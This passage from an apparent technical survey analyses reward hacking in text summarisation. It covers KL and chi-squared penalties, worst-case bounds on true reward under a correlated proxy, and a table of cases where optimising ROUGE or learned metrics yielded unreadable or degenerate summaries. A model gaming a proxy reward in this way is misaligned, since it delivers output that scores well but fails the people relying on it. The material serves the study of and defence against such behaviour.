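For single pieces of text, χ² is the average of π(*y*)/π_base(*y*) over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. Like KL, it measures distance from the base policy, but it uses the ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm, so it penalises rare outputs much more. In the example with the absurd score of 1,000, KL was 0.08 but χ² is 100. At ρ = 0.3, the penalty of 9.5 exceeds the proxy gain of 7.1, so the trick no longer works.

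If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy can achieve this, and the safest choice may be to keep the base policy. It also assumes that the new policy only does things the base policy sometimes does. Applying it requires knowing ρ, which takes human ratings or another trusted measure of quality.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the limit by working out the worst true reward that is compatible with the correlation:

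true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For best-of-N, χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). This table applies the formula to normally distributed proxy scores:

| N | Proxy gain | True gain if jointly normal, ρ = 0.3 | Worst case, ρ = 0.3 | Worst case, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | −0.85 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | −5.50 | −0.60 |

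With a correlation of 0.3, picking the better of two summaries is safe on average, but picking the best of ten might do harm. Even a correlation of 0.9 guarantees nothing when picking the best of 100. The negative figures show what would happen if the true reward dropped sharply for exactly the outputs with the highest scores, which is unlikely, but a correlation alone can't rule it out.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings. In the language model setting, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The base policy scored 16.4 on the true reward, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.2. Training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and with a χ² penalty to 16.9, but the difference between the two penalties is well within the variation between runs. Both results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward,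 which a developer normally can't measure.

In tasks with many steps, small changes in each action can add up to a very different situation. In a simulation where a policy gave insulin to patients with diabetes, penalizing the policy's actions led to better results than the base policy only when the penalty also covered the patients' resulting glucose levels.

Liu and colleagues trained policies directly against the worst case and report better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But neither method protects against situations the base policy never reaches, where the true reward could be anything. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so in theory it can produce almost any text, but this helps little if a text is so rare that nobody has ever rated anything like it.

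### The cases compared

| Case | Proxy | Optimisation | Human check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sjöbergh, 2007 | ROUGE recall | Program built to score well | Inspection of the text | Beat human summaries on ROUGE, but unreadable |
| APRIL, 2018 | Ranking learned from U* | Ten answers, then a search over whole sentences | 7 readers, 3 topics | All preferred it to SPPI |
| APRIL's reader study, 2019 | U* | None; ordinary extracts | 12 readers, 120 choices | Agreement rose with the gap in U* |
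| Paulus and colleagues, ROUGE only | ROUGE-L | Reinforcement learning, word by word | 5 raters, 100 articles | Readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 |
| Paulus and colleagues, mixed | ROUGE-L and next-word loss | The same, held back by the second term | The same | Readability rose to 7.04 |
| Böhm and colleagues | ROUGE or learned reward | Reinforcement learning on sentence selection | 3 raters, 20 articles | Learned reward rated higher on 75% of articles |
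| Stiennon and colleagues, ROUGE | ROUGE | Best of up to 2,048 | Paid labellers | Quality peaked early, then fell |
| Stiennon and colleagues, reward model | Learned reward | Reinforcement learning, up to a KL of about 250 | Paid labellers | Quality rose, then fell |
| Yan and colleagues | BLEURT | Reinforcement learning, word by word | None; other metrics | One hotel review for many sentences |
| Kovacs and colleagues | One neural metric | Best of 128 | One rater per passage | Usually no better than no selection, sometimes worse |

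APRIL's simulated user and the reward used by Paulus and colleagues both relied on ROUGE, but APRIL had far less room to exploit it because it could only select whole sentences. There are about 159 million ways to choose four sentences from ten articles of 25 sentences each, whereas a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ texts of 100 words, nearly all of them nonsense. Using whole sentences also limits how unreadable a summary can be. In the example with *c* and *r*, if readability can't drop below 0.5, the highest-scoring summary has a quality of 1.87 instead of 1.

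The length limit also mattered, because it stopped APRIL from raising recall by adding text. And APRIL did not optimise U* very hard. It had few answers to learn from, so its learned ranking was too inaccurate to lead the search to the summaries that U* overrated most.

The 2019 study may also have missed some harm because it asked readers about content rather than writing and didn't include summaries optimised directly for U*.
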